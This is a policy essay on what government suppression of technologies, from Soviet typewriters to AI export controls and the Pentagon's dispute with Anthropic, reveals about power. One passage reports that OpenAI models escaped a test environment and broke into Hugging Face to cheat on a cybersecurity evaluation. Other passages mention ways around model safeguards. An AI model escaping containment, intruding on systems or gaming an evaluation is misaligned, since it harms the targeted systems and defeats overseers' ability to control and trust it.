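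Soviet offices and shops had to give the KGB, the secret police, a typed sample from every typewriter they owned. In *Eroding the Soviet "Culture of Secrecy"*, Mikoyan (2001) describes a case at the Moscow institute where he later worked. The KGB matched an illegal social-democratic journal to a typewriter belonging to the director's secretary, who had let her son-in-law use it. The journal's makers had produced only a few dozen copies, but five or six young people spent a year in jail. The only typewriter Mikoyan knew of that the KGB could not trace was in his own home. An East German factory had given it to his father, Anastas, a leading Soviet politician.

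Photocopiers were harder to control. The KGB could not stop state institutes from importing them, so it relied on signed permissions and guarded rooms. When the director of another institute learned of illicit copying and ordered his staff to stop it, the only result was larger bribes. Staff at a Moscow newspaper got into the locked copying office after hours in 1987, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Xerox, KGB, and other tidbits*.

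These controls are good evidence that communist rulers feared what citizens might do with the machines. But the rulers' own ministries were full of typewriters, and they wanted to suppress only the copying that they could not supervise or trace.

In the 1980s, one part of the Hungarian state helped spread photocopiers while others tried to control them. A 1984 directive, hvg.hu reports, put copiers under the same rules as printing presses and let the police inspect them. A year later, the Hungarian Academy of Sciences and the financier George Soros's foundation began helping institutions buy copiers, and 113 institutions bought them in the first year. A senior Interior Ministry official had recently warned a librarian that the machines were a risk to state security.

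### Encryption

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the American government treated strong encryption products as munitions and restricted their export. Michael Froomkin's *It Came From Planet Clipper* (1996) points out that people inside the United States could legally make and use any encryption. The export controls probably still slowed the spread of strong encryption there, because many firms preferred to sell one version everywhere.

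For domestic use, the Clinton administration proposed the Clipper chip in 1993. The chip would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but government agencies would hold copies of the keys, which police could obtain with legal authorisation. This arrangement is called key escrow. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) recounts how both the Clipper chip and the export controls failed. Few people wanted a telephone to which the government had a key, and in 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found a way to use the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. By about 2000 the administration had relaxed the export controls and given up on controlling encryption at home.

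This defeat has two main explanations. The journalist Jamie Bartlett, in *Under the radar* (2015), credits the cypherpunks, a group of Californian libertarians who developed and shared privacy tools. The programmer Phil Zimmermann had also released his encryption program PGP for free. *A Milestone in Encryption Control* argues that key escrow failed because it threatened the worldwide growth of American technology companies. The explanations are compatible, since export controls hurt American firms more once foreigners could get good encryption elsewhere. But if business interests were decisive, the defeat shows the influence of large companies at least as much as the power of individuals with computers.

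American intelligence agencies then found other ways to spy. According to Sarah Myers West's *Cryptographic imaginaries and the networked public* (2018), the National Security Agency weakened a random number generator in an official encryption standard, which made supposedly secure messages easier to break. Bartlett sees some of the programmes that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013 as the agencies' response to losing the earlier fight. So encryption and mass surveillance spread at the same time.

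The dispute has since moved to the companies that store people's data. Apple's Advanced Data Protection keeps the keys to a user's online backups on the user's own devices, so Apple cannot read most of the backups even if a court orders it to. The British government secretly served Apple with a technical capability notice, an order to stay able to help investigators. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the feature from British users. The government refused to admit that the notice existed until 19 November 2026, when the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a court that hears national security cases, confirmed it in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026). The tribunal has not yet considered whether the notice is lawful. A hearing is expected in the first half of 2027, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026).

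In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a law that would let authorities order messaging services to scan private messages, including encrypted ones, for child sexual abuse material. The member states' governments agreed on a version without compulsory scanning in November 2025. Earlier that year, the Commission had published a plan to give police better access to data, including new decryption tools for Europol, the EU's police agency.

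These demands show that police forces regard encryption as an obstacle. The police are probably right, but this does not mean that encryption weakens the state as a whole. Governments rely on it to protect their own secrets, and West notes that some former national security officials also support strong encryption for the public.

### Nuclear weapons and facial recognition

States try to stop others from getting nuclear weapons because the weapons make their owners so strong, so suppression is not a reliable sign that a technology empowers ordinary people. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 allows five states to keep nuclear weapons, and all other members promise never to acquire them. States have used sanctions, sabotage and air strikes to stop others from building the bomb, but those that have it almost never give it up.

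The argument is partly right about nuclear weapons. If forty states had the bomb, the present nuclear powers would have a smaller share of power among states, which is partly why they oppose its spread. But none of the forty governments would be weaker against its own citizens. A technology can therefore disperse power between states while leaving it concentrated within them.

Facial recognition poses a different problem for the argument. In May 2019 San Francisco banned its own police and other city departments from using it. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. In both cases, governments restricted their own use of a technology that strengthens them.

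A defender of the argument could reply that these bans are not really suppression by the powerful, because elected politicians were acting for citizens who feared the police. That is fair, but it means we have to know whom a ban protects before we can infer anything from it. The bans also leave gaps. In 2024 The Washington Post reported that San Francisco's police had asked other forces to run facial recognition searches for them. The EU's ban does not cover national security, and police can still search recorded footage under certain conditions.

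### Why some rulers block innovation

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, gives a general theory of why a ruler would block an innovation that would make his country richer and give him more to tax. Economic change can erode the advantages an incumbent has over his rivals, so the ruler has to weigh the extra income against a greater risk of losing power. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the political replacement effect.

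Suppose, with invented numbers, that being in power is worth 100 to a ruler. Railways would raise this to 110, but only if he remains in power, and losing power leaves him with nothing. His choice depends on how likely he is to be overthrown or voted out:

| Ruler's position | Risk if he allows railways | Risk if he blocks them | Value of allowing | Value of blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entrenched | 2% | 0% | 107.8 | 100 |
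| Insecure, with weak competition | 25% | 5% | 82.5 | 95 |
| Facing strong competition | 25% | 40% | 82.5 | 60 |

An entrenched ruler allows railways because hardly anything can remove him. A ruler with strong competitors allows them because people will replace him if he holds the economy back. Only an insecure ruler with weak competition blocks them. The railways are the same in all three cases, so blocking them reflects the ruler's fear of being replaced, not the technology.

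Acemoglu and Robinson also conclude that rulers are more likely to block innovation when they have more to lose, and less likely when they face a foreign threat. If a country without railways would probably lose its next war, the insecure ruler's risk from blocking them might be 30% instead of 5%. Blocking would then be worth only 70 to him, so he would build them.

The theory fits the history of railways fairly well. In the early nineteenth century, the rulers of Russia and Austria were slow to allow railways, partly because they feared unrest, whereas Britain and the German states built them quickly. Russia changed course after it lost the Crimean War in 1856. However, the economists chose these few cases to illustrate their theory, so the cases are not a strong test of it.

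The theory also exposes a gap in the last step of the argument from suppression. A ruler's fear of a technology shows only that he expects to lose. The technology can threaten him without spreading power, because his replacement may be just as powerful. The Weimar government kept the Nazis off the radio for good reason, but radio did not decentralise power when the Nazis took over the stations.

### Four questions to ask about a ban

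To learn anything from a ban, we need to know who wants it and why, whose use it limits, and whether it works.

The people behind a ban may be protecting their livelihood rather than political power. Coşgel and colleagues mention that the scribes' guild of Paris delayed printing there for about twenty years because printers threatened its members' trade. The guild's resistance doesn't show that printing also threatened the king's power.

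Most bans also leave some people free to use the technology. American export controls applied to foreigners, and Romania's typewriter decree to Romanians. The Ottoman government gave firearms to its standing infantry early on but was slower to give them to the provincial cavalry, partly because it wanted to limit the spread of weapons in the countryside. When a government keeps a technology for itself, it probably expects the technology to strengthen whoever has it. That could be a reason to think wider access would spread power or, as with nuclear weapons, a reason to be glad of the ban.

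An institution's stated reason for suppressing a technology may be sincere but incomplete. Officials who want access to encrypted messages usually cite terrorism and child abuse. Bartlett, who welcomes the spread of privacy tools, agrees that terrorists and abusers benefit from them. Even if the officials are right about this, access to everyone's messages would still give the state more power over people who have done nothing wrong.

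Rulers can also be mistaken about what threatens them. Mikoyan recalls that the Soviet Communist Party condemned even genetics and cybernetics as "anti-Soviet". Research on inheritance seems unlikely to have endangered the party, but banning it badly damaged Soviet biology.

### When suppression fails

An institution that tries to suppress a technology mainly shows what its leaders believe about it. When the attempt fails, we also learn about the technology itself. If a state with police, prisons and a strong motive cannot stop people from using something, it has probably not found a chokepoint that it can control.

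This makes a failed ban better evidence of decentralisation than an attempted one. In the second version of the invented example, governments tried to ban 60 technologies that weakened them and 50 that strengthened them. Suppose they fail to suppress 40 of the 60 but only 10 of the 50, because things that anyone can copy and hide are both harder to ban and more likely to weaken governments. Of the 50 technologies that survive, 40 (80%) weaken governments, compared with 55% of all the technologies that governments tried to ban.

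A ban can fail because the government made little effort, or because a powerful industry opposed it, as may have happened with key escrow. Even when a technology survives a ban, ordinary people may not gain power from it. Governments have failed for decades to eliminate illegal drugs, and in several countries large criminal organisations have benefited most.

A failed ban can also succeed later if a chokepoint appears. PGP was hard to suppress because anyone could copy it, but most people never used it. Encryption became common when companies such as Apple and WhatsApp built it into products that people already had. Now a government that wants to read British users' backups can put pressure on one company instead of millions of people. Britons can still encrypt their own files with free software, and Apple users elsewhere still had Advanced Data Protection in November 2026. But Britons who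 relied on Apple to encrypt their backups have lost that protection, so the British government has partly succeeded where the Clinton administration failed.

Enforcing restrictions on a technology can centralise power. To control typewriters, the Romanian police had to find out who owned one and why, and the KGB collected type samples that could be used to identify a typewriter's user. The Clipper chip would have required a central store of keys to private conversations. The Ottoman state legalised printing under an exclusive licence, with a committee to check the books, so it had a say over every title from the start. A government that enforces such rules may know more about its citizens than it would have if nobody had invented the technology.

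The effect of suppressing a technology depends on how well the enforcement works. Soviet photocopying rules mostly led to bribes. In Romania, however, underground publishing never reached the level of other communist countries, which Radio Romania International's *The underground press in communist Romania* attributes to the country's unusually repressive political police. Typewriters were equally cheap and simple in both countries, but anyone in Romania who wanted to type a leaflet had to consider that the police knew about the machine.

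## What do governments' attempts to restrict AI show?

What a restriction on AI shows depends partly on whose use it limits, as with typewriters and encryption. Governments today mostly limit rival countries, the public, or the companies that develop the models. They have put far fewer limits on themselves, though a few exist, such as the EU's rules on police facial recognition. In early 2026 the American government blacklisted a company that insisted on two limits on the government's use of AI.

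### Rivals abroad

Since October 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. Very few companies can design or make these chips, which makes the supply easier for the US government to restrict. Chips are also harder to smuggle than files, because each one has to be physically moved. But the government has since loosened the policy. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia, the leading AI chipmaker, could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its best, to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25% of the revenue. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge such sales case by case. A government may accept a stronger rival in exchange for revenue, much as the sultan in Coşgel and colleagues' model might accept some loss of legitimacy.

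Controls on the models themselves are newer. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule on exporting the weights (the trained parameters) of advanced models, but it did not cover weights that developers had already published. The Trump administration chose not to enforce the rule, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown.

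On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department went much further in a letter to a single company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign staff in the United States, access to its new Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Officials had reportedly heard of a way around the safeguards that stop the models from helping hackers. Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the company had seen evidence only of a narrow weakness, and that other public models could find the same software flaws. On 26 June the department let some "trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again. It later withdrew the controls on both models, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude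 Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports.

A measure aimed at foreigners thus cut off Americans too. It also showed how easily a government can suppress a hosted model, which runs only on computers its developer controls. The Clinton administration had no such control over PGP. The order's legal basis was doubtful. Mayer Brown points out that the department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely does not count as an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

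China may also restrict its exports. In July, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) described reports that the Chinese government was considering controls on new open-weight models, although it had previously welcomed their spread.

### The public

The Chinese government restricts what its public can do with AI. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to prevent it from producing content that could undermine the state. Services that might influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register with the government. This resembles Romania's typewriter register, except that the supplier registers instead of the user.

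In the United States, the main dispute is over Chinese open-weight models, which many American companies use because they are cheap and easy to adapt. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. American officials accuse some Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another developer's model. In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table". However, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any company on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, over distillation.

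The proposals since then have been mild. In November, officials were considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but it was unclear whether this would become a rule (Reuters, carried in ChinaTechNews' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on the risks of Chinese models. It first recommends building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running. None of these measures would stop an American from downloading an open-weight model and running it at home.

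A ban on open-weight models would also be weak evidence that officials fear citizens with AI, because companies that compete with those models want one too. Uren cites a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban every three to five months. Like the scribes of Paris, these companies have income to protect. Other businesses want open-weight models to stay available. Dille (2026) reports in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to them.

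### What a ban on open-weight models could reach

Suppose the United States did ban open-weight models. A large one might have a trillion parameters. If each takes up half a byte, the whole model is:

1,000,000,000,000 × 0.5 bytes = 500 gigabytes

That fits on a portable hard drive, and people in many countries already have copies of models like this. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it. The House Homeland Security Committee compares the problem with removing the Chinese company Huawei's equipment from American phone networks, for which Congress set aside $5 billion. A model is much harder to trace than a radio on a mast because people can alter it, rename it and build it into other products.

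A large model is harder to run in secret than to store. Running it at a useful speed requires fitting those 500 gigabytes in the memory of AI chips, which takes at least seven chips with 80 gigabytes each. Few people own that many, so most users rent them from a cloud company or pay someone else to run the model. The government could order these companies to stop. It could also make American websites take down the files, and it could forbid businesses to use the models. Most businesses would obey, because they have auditors and can't afford to lose a lawsuit. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

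The effect of a restriction also depends on what it restricts. Zhipu, a Chinese company also known as Z.ai, is already on the US Entity List, which mainly limits what Americans may sell to it. Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open-weight models, still used a Zhipu model in July 2026.

A ban would probably shift power mainly by stopping new open-weight releases. If both the American and Chinese governments stopped them, people could still do everything their existing copies allow, but they would lose power relative to those who control hosted models as those models improved. If only the American government did so, developers elsewhere would keep publishing. An essay in Just Security argues that closing down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models.

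Banning an AI model would probably have a similar result to Britain's pressure on Apple over encrypted backups. Most people and companies would lose access, but a determined minority, including criminals and foreign spies, would keep it.

### The developers

Some lawmakers want to control AI by giving governments power over the companies that build frontier models. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would require these companies to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would also override state AI laws. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

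The Ban Superintelligence Act, whose supporters include Representatives Greg Casar and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Senator Bernie Sanders, is more drastic. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to issue permits for work on "advanced" AI, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for the worst offenders, according to *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026). The EU's AI Act, by contrast, is already law.

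| Measure | What the government could do | Who limits that power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate draft | Block the release of certain models it judges unsafe | Federal courts, if a company challenges the decision | Talks stalled by 29 September 2026; senators had published no text by mid-September |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Grant or refuse permits and inspect all of a lab's systems and sites | The department itself decides what counts as "advanced" | A House bill, not yet law on 11 November 2026 |
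| EU AI Act | Evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU courts can review its decisions | The European Commission has had these powers since 2 August 2026 |

The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so supporters of the Ban Superintelligence Act will probably have to introduce it again. Democrats will then have a majority, but it is unclear how many of them support the bill.

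All three measures would move power from a few companies to a government, but this would not necessarily make power more concentrated overall. At present a company can decide alone whether to release a dangerous model. A government veto that courts can review would involve both the government and the courts in that decision. A department that sets the limits of its own authority is a much weaker check. The Senate draft would also take power from the states, which is why Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups asked senators to let states add their own rules to a federal minimum.

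Some developers want such laws, too. In its June statement, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The company may be sincere, or it may expect to cope with regulation better than its smaller rivals. Either way, these bills are not simply government attempts to suppress a technology against its makers' wishes.

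### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, the company wanted to restrict the government. Most of the facts are undisputed, and *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets them out in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not directly see what the Pentagon did with its model.

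In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law does not address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company provide Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential to it.

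Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Hegseth formally designated the company on 3 March.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and had denied it a fair process. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and its officials had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after blacklisting it. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to choose a different supplier.

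On 8 April, the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court gave more weight to the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war than to one company's financial losses. On 25 September, it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At the hearing in May, both judges in the majority had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the company might be enough to justify the designation (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

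On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation that the Washington court upheld remains in place.

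The Pentagon's side has a serious argument for choosing another supplier, but a weaker one for stopping unrelated companies from dealing with Anthropic. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, writes that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military can't rely on a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses of a critical technology. Voters can replace a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic.

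The dispute strongly suggests that the Pentagon sees AI as a source of power for itself, since it wanted fewer limits on its own use and threatened to use the law to take the model. The dispute doesn't prove that officials planned mass surveillance, because they might have objected to a supplier vetoing any use, even one they never intended. Still, "lawful" use could include a lot of surveillance. For example, a capable model could combine the location data that federal agencies buy without a warrant into a detailed record of someone's life.

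The dispute also shows the limits of a company's power over the state. Keymolen and van der Haak worry that AI will shift power from governments to their suppliers. In this case the supplier, Anthropic, had one of the best models in the world but could not enforce its own terms, and the government could threaten Anthropic's business with other companies. Anthropic's main protection was the courts, which disagreed with each other.

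### Does restriction itself centralise power?

Some people oppose restrictions on AI because they expect restrictions to concentrate power more than AI would by itself. The AI researcher Quintin Pope thinks AI favours centralisation even without restrictions, partly because he expects AIs to be easy to control, but that regulation can weaken or strengthen this tendency. A pause would let other companies catch up if it bound all the leading ones, but if it bound only some of them, the rest would pull further ahead.

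Suppose two leading companies are level and everyone else is eight months behind. If both leaders pause for six months while the others continue, their lead shrinks to two months. If only one leader pauses, the other ends up six months ahead of it and stays eight months ahead of everyone else, so one company leads instead of two.

This assumes that the followers progress independently. If they learn partly from the leaders' models, for instance through distillation, pausing the leaders will also slow the followers. The leaders also keep their chips and staff, so they may quickly regain their lead when the pause ends. And a pause in one country may mainly help a rival government. Like the spread of nuclear weapons, that might distribute power among more states without giving citizens any more of it.

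Pope is more worried about licences. If a panel can decide which uses of AI are appropriate, control of the panel brings power and becomes worth fighting over. He would therefore let officials decide only on narrow safety grounds, using objective measures where possible. The Ban Superintelligence Act does badly on this test, because its new department could keep changing the definition of the technology it regulates. The EU's law does better. It presumes a model poses systemic risk, and imposes extra duties, if training took more than 10^25 calculations, although the Commission can change this threshold.

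The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object more broadly to keeping powerful AI in a few hands, a policy they call non-proliferation. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that this policy is hard to enforce because knowledge spreads and costs fall. They also think it makes society fragile, because everyone depends on the same few systems and a single failure can do enormous damage. They prefer resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that it can cope even when dangerous people have AI. For example, defenders can use AI to find and fix software flaws before attackers exploit them.

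An incident in July 2026 supports them. OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Uren, Hugging Face tried to investigate with hosted frontier models, but their safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers and blocked the work. It then ran Zhipu's GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware and analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. A ban on such models would have prevented Hugging Face from using it.

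The case for limiting access is that some harm is irreversible and defenders may be too slow. Safeguards on a published model offer little protection because anyone with some skill can remove them. The House Homeland Security Committee says that removing them from Zhipu's newest model costs a few thousand dollars. An American developer had found that model about as good at building cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, which five months earlier had been too dangerous for general release. The committee also cites reports that an attacker used an open-source tool running on a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks. The committee's warnings deserve some caution because it relied partly on American developers that compete with Zhipu and DeepSeek, but Özcan and colleagues also say that users can bypass the safeguards of open-weight models.

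The strength of this case depends on the type of harm. After a cyberattack, defenders can often repair the software and restore their data, so resilience is a reasonable answer. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, a vaccine might take months, and nobody could withdraw the model in the meantime. A society might therefore accept some concentration of power to prevent biological attacks but not to prevent ordinary hacking.

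Governments can also choose policies between a ban and unrestricted release. An article in Tech Policy Press calls banning open models a terrible idea, but argues that their developers should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. A government can ask for staged access, as when Mythos 5 returned first to organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. This gives the selected organisations an advantage for a few weeks while they repair their systems. If access never opens to everyone else, staged access creates the lasting inequality in access to the best models that Pope considers among the most dangerous results of regulation.

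### Subsidy, use and restriction

Governments also fund and use AI, so their restrictions alone are an incomplete guide to what they expect from it. Unlike the Romanian government, which didn't subsidise typewriters for dissidents, the Chinese government supports companies that give their models away. The House Homeland Security Committee reports that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with the help of state investment funds and subsidised compute, and that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence".

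The Chinese government also makes AI services register at home. This is consistent with its policy on open models if it expects them to increase China's influence abroad and believes it can control how most Chinese people use them by controlling the companies that offer them. American policy has a similar logic. The US government buys AI for its own agencies and resists limits on how they use it, while trying to keep the best chips from its rivals. According to Judge Lin's ruling, it was discussing using Anthropic's new Mythos model for sensitive work even after it had blacklisted the company.

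Both governments therefore behave as if AI strengthens whoever has the most of it. This is closer to how the Ottomans treated firearms than to how communist governments treated typewriters. If they saw AI mainly as a threat to their power at home, we would expect them to subsidise it less and restrict private use much more, especially in China.

Governments may be wrong about this. Most of the evidence also concerns competition between states, so it is weak evidence of how AI will affect the balance of power between a state and its citizens. The domestic evidence is more limited. China's registration rules suggest that its government sees some political danger in public use of AI, and the Pentagon dispute suggests that the American government expects to gain from using AI with fewer restrictions.

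The restrictions show that control over AI depends heavily on how developers distribute it. The American government got Fable 5 switched off for everyone with one letter, but it could not do that to a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. This is better evidence about AI under present conditions than evidence that AI must centralise power. Ordinary users' independence therefore depends on whether someone keeps publishing capable models. For the strongest ones, that decision currently rests with a few Chinese companies and a government that may soon stop them.

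## Does the cost of building and running AI keep it in a few hands?

Training one of the best models now costs billions of dollars, which favours a few very rich companies. But the price of any given level of ability has fallen faster than the price of electricity or computing ever did. The best models can keep getting more expensive to train while the abilities of earlier models keep getting cheaper.

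### Why large producers have an advantage

AI models generally become more capable when developers use more compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, calls this scaling "the key to AI progress" in *AI in 2030*, though better algorithms and data matter too. Developers can use scaling laws, which are formulas based on past training runs, to predict how much a model will improve with more compute. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, point out that these formulas make huge investments less risky. They cite estimates that the compute behind leading models grew about 4.1-fold a year over 15 years. Spending on it grew more slowly, about 3.1-fold a year, because chips became cheaper.

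Training is a fixed cost, since the developer pays it before the first customer arrives and pays no more if a billion customers follow. Serving each customer costs much less. If training costs *F*, serving one user for a year costs *c*, and there are *n* users, then:

average cost per user = *F*/*n* + *c*

Suppose that *F* is $4 billion and *c* is $20. The average cost per user is $24 for a company with a billion users and $420 for one with ten million. The smaller company cannot match the larger one's price without losing money on every user. A single model can also write code, plan holidays and check contracts, so the larger company can spread its training cost over many industries as well as many people.

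This advantage shrinks as the cost of serving each user rises. An AI agent that works for hours uses far more compute than a chatbot that answers a question. If *c* is $500 instead of $20, the two companies' average costs are $504 and $900, so the smaller company's average cost is less than twice the larger one's, instead of more than seventeen times. Agents may therefore weaken this economy of scale, although a company that buys chips and electricity in bulk will probably still serve its users more cheaply.

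### What the best models cost in 2026

Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that the compute for training Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million. If spending continued to grow 3.09-fold a year, the equivalent figure for 2026 would be:

$130 million × 3.09³ = $3.8 billion

This is only an extrapolation, but it roughly agrees with what people in the industry say. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the "all-in" cost of training a new version of a frontier model in the billions. His figure probably covers more than the final training run, while the $130 million covers only that run. Konwinski wants public money for an open research centre, so he has some reason to stress how much the leading companies spend.

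Developers also need compute to run experiments and serve customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's compute spending at almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

The companies that build data centres spend even more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending has quadrupled since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together, that is up to $740 billion, though some of it pays for ordinary cloud services and warehouses.

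### From lithography to models

Only a few companies operate at each stage of the supply chain. Some of the shares below are at least a year old, and the chip design figure has probably changed most.

| Stage | Leading companies | How concentrated it is |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography, which prints circuits onto silicon | ASML | The only seller of the extreme ultraviolet machines used for the most advanced chips |
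| Chip making | TSMC | About 70% of contract chipmaking revenue in 2025 |
| Fast memory for AI chips | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Almost the whole market in 2025 |
| Chip design | Nvidia | 98% of data-centre graphics chips, by an early 2024 estimate |
| Rented data centres | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | About 63% of cloud infrastructure spending in mid-2025 |
| Frontier models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | The three companies at or near the top of Epoch AI's index in October 2026 |

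The first two stages are the clearest chokepoints. Nvidia now has a serious competitor in Google, which designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with as much computing power as two million of Nvidia's H100 chips. That was twice the computing power it shipped in the previous quarter. This competition weakens Nvidia's position, but both companies still depend on TSMC to make their leading chips, and TSMC makes them on ASML's machines.

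A chokepoint early in the supply chain doesn't necessarily concentrate power over AI itself. ASML doesn't control what a chatbot tells people, and TSMC would rather have many customers than one. The risk of concentration is greater when chips are scarce, because the companies that can pay for them years in advance get them first. Governments can also use these chokepoints, as the American government does when it requires licences for chip exports.

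The supply of compute has become very unequal. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Even so, Chinese companies publish the strongest open-weight models, so a shortage of compute has not left them far behind the frontier.

### How many companies can compete?

The number of companies near the frontier has grown quickly. At the end of 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft, whose products both ran on OpenAI's models, received 69% of spending on generative AI. Korinek and Vipra found that by November 2024, 16 developers had made a model better than the original GPT-4. On a popular leaderboard where people compare two answers without knowing which model wrote them, the best model had only a 55% chance of beating the second best. Elon Musk's xAI reached third place within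 17 months of its founding.

The frontier in late 2026 is somewhat narrower. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon close behind. A customer who wants to switch is much better off with three companies than with one, but three is still very few if AI becomes essential to most work.

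Fierce competition now may also lead to concentration later. If several companies sell nearly identical models, they can undercut each other until prices barely cover the cost of serving customers. None of them then earns enough to pay for training, and those with the least money drop out. Something similar happened to online platforms in the early 2000s, when many companies lost money for years before a few came to dominate.

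Korinek and Vipra think AI could go the same way, but they leave the question open. If selling AI brings in $100 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and staying at the frontier costs each company $20 billion a year, the market can support at most five such companies. If the cost of staying at the frontier triples while that income doubles, the market can support only three. If the cost triples while the income grows fivefold, it can support eight. Rising costs therefore reduce the number of competitors only if they grow faster than the income from AI.

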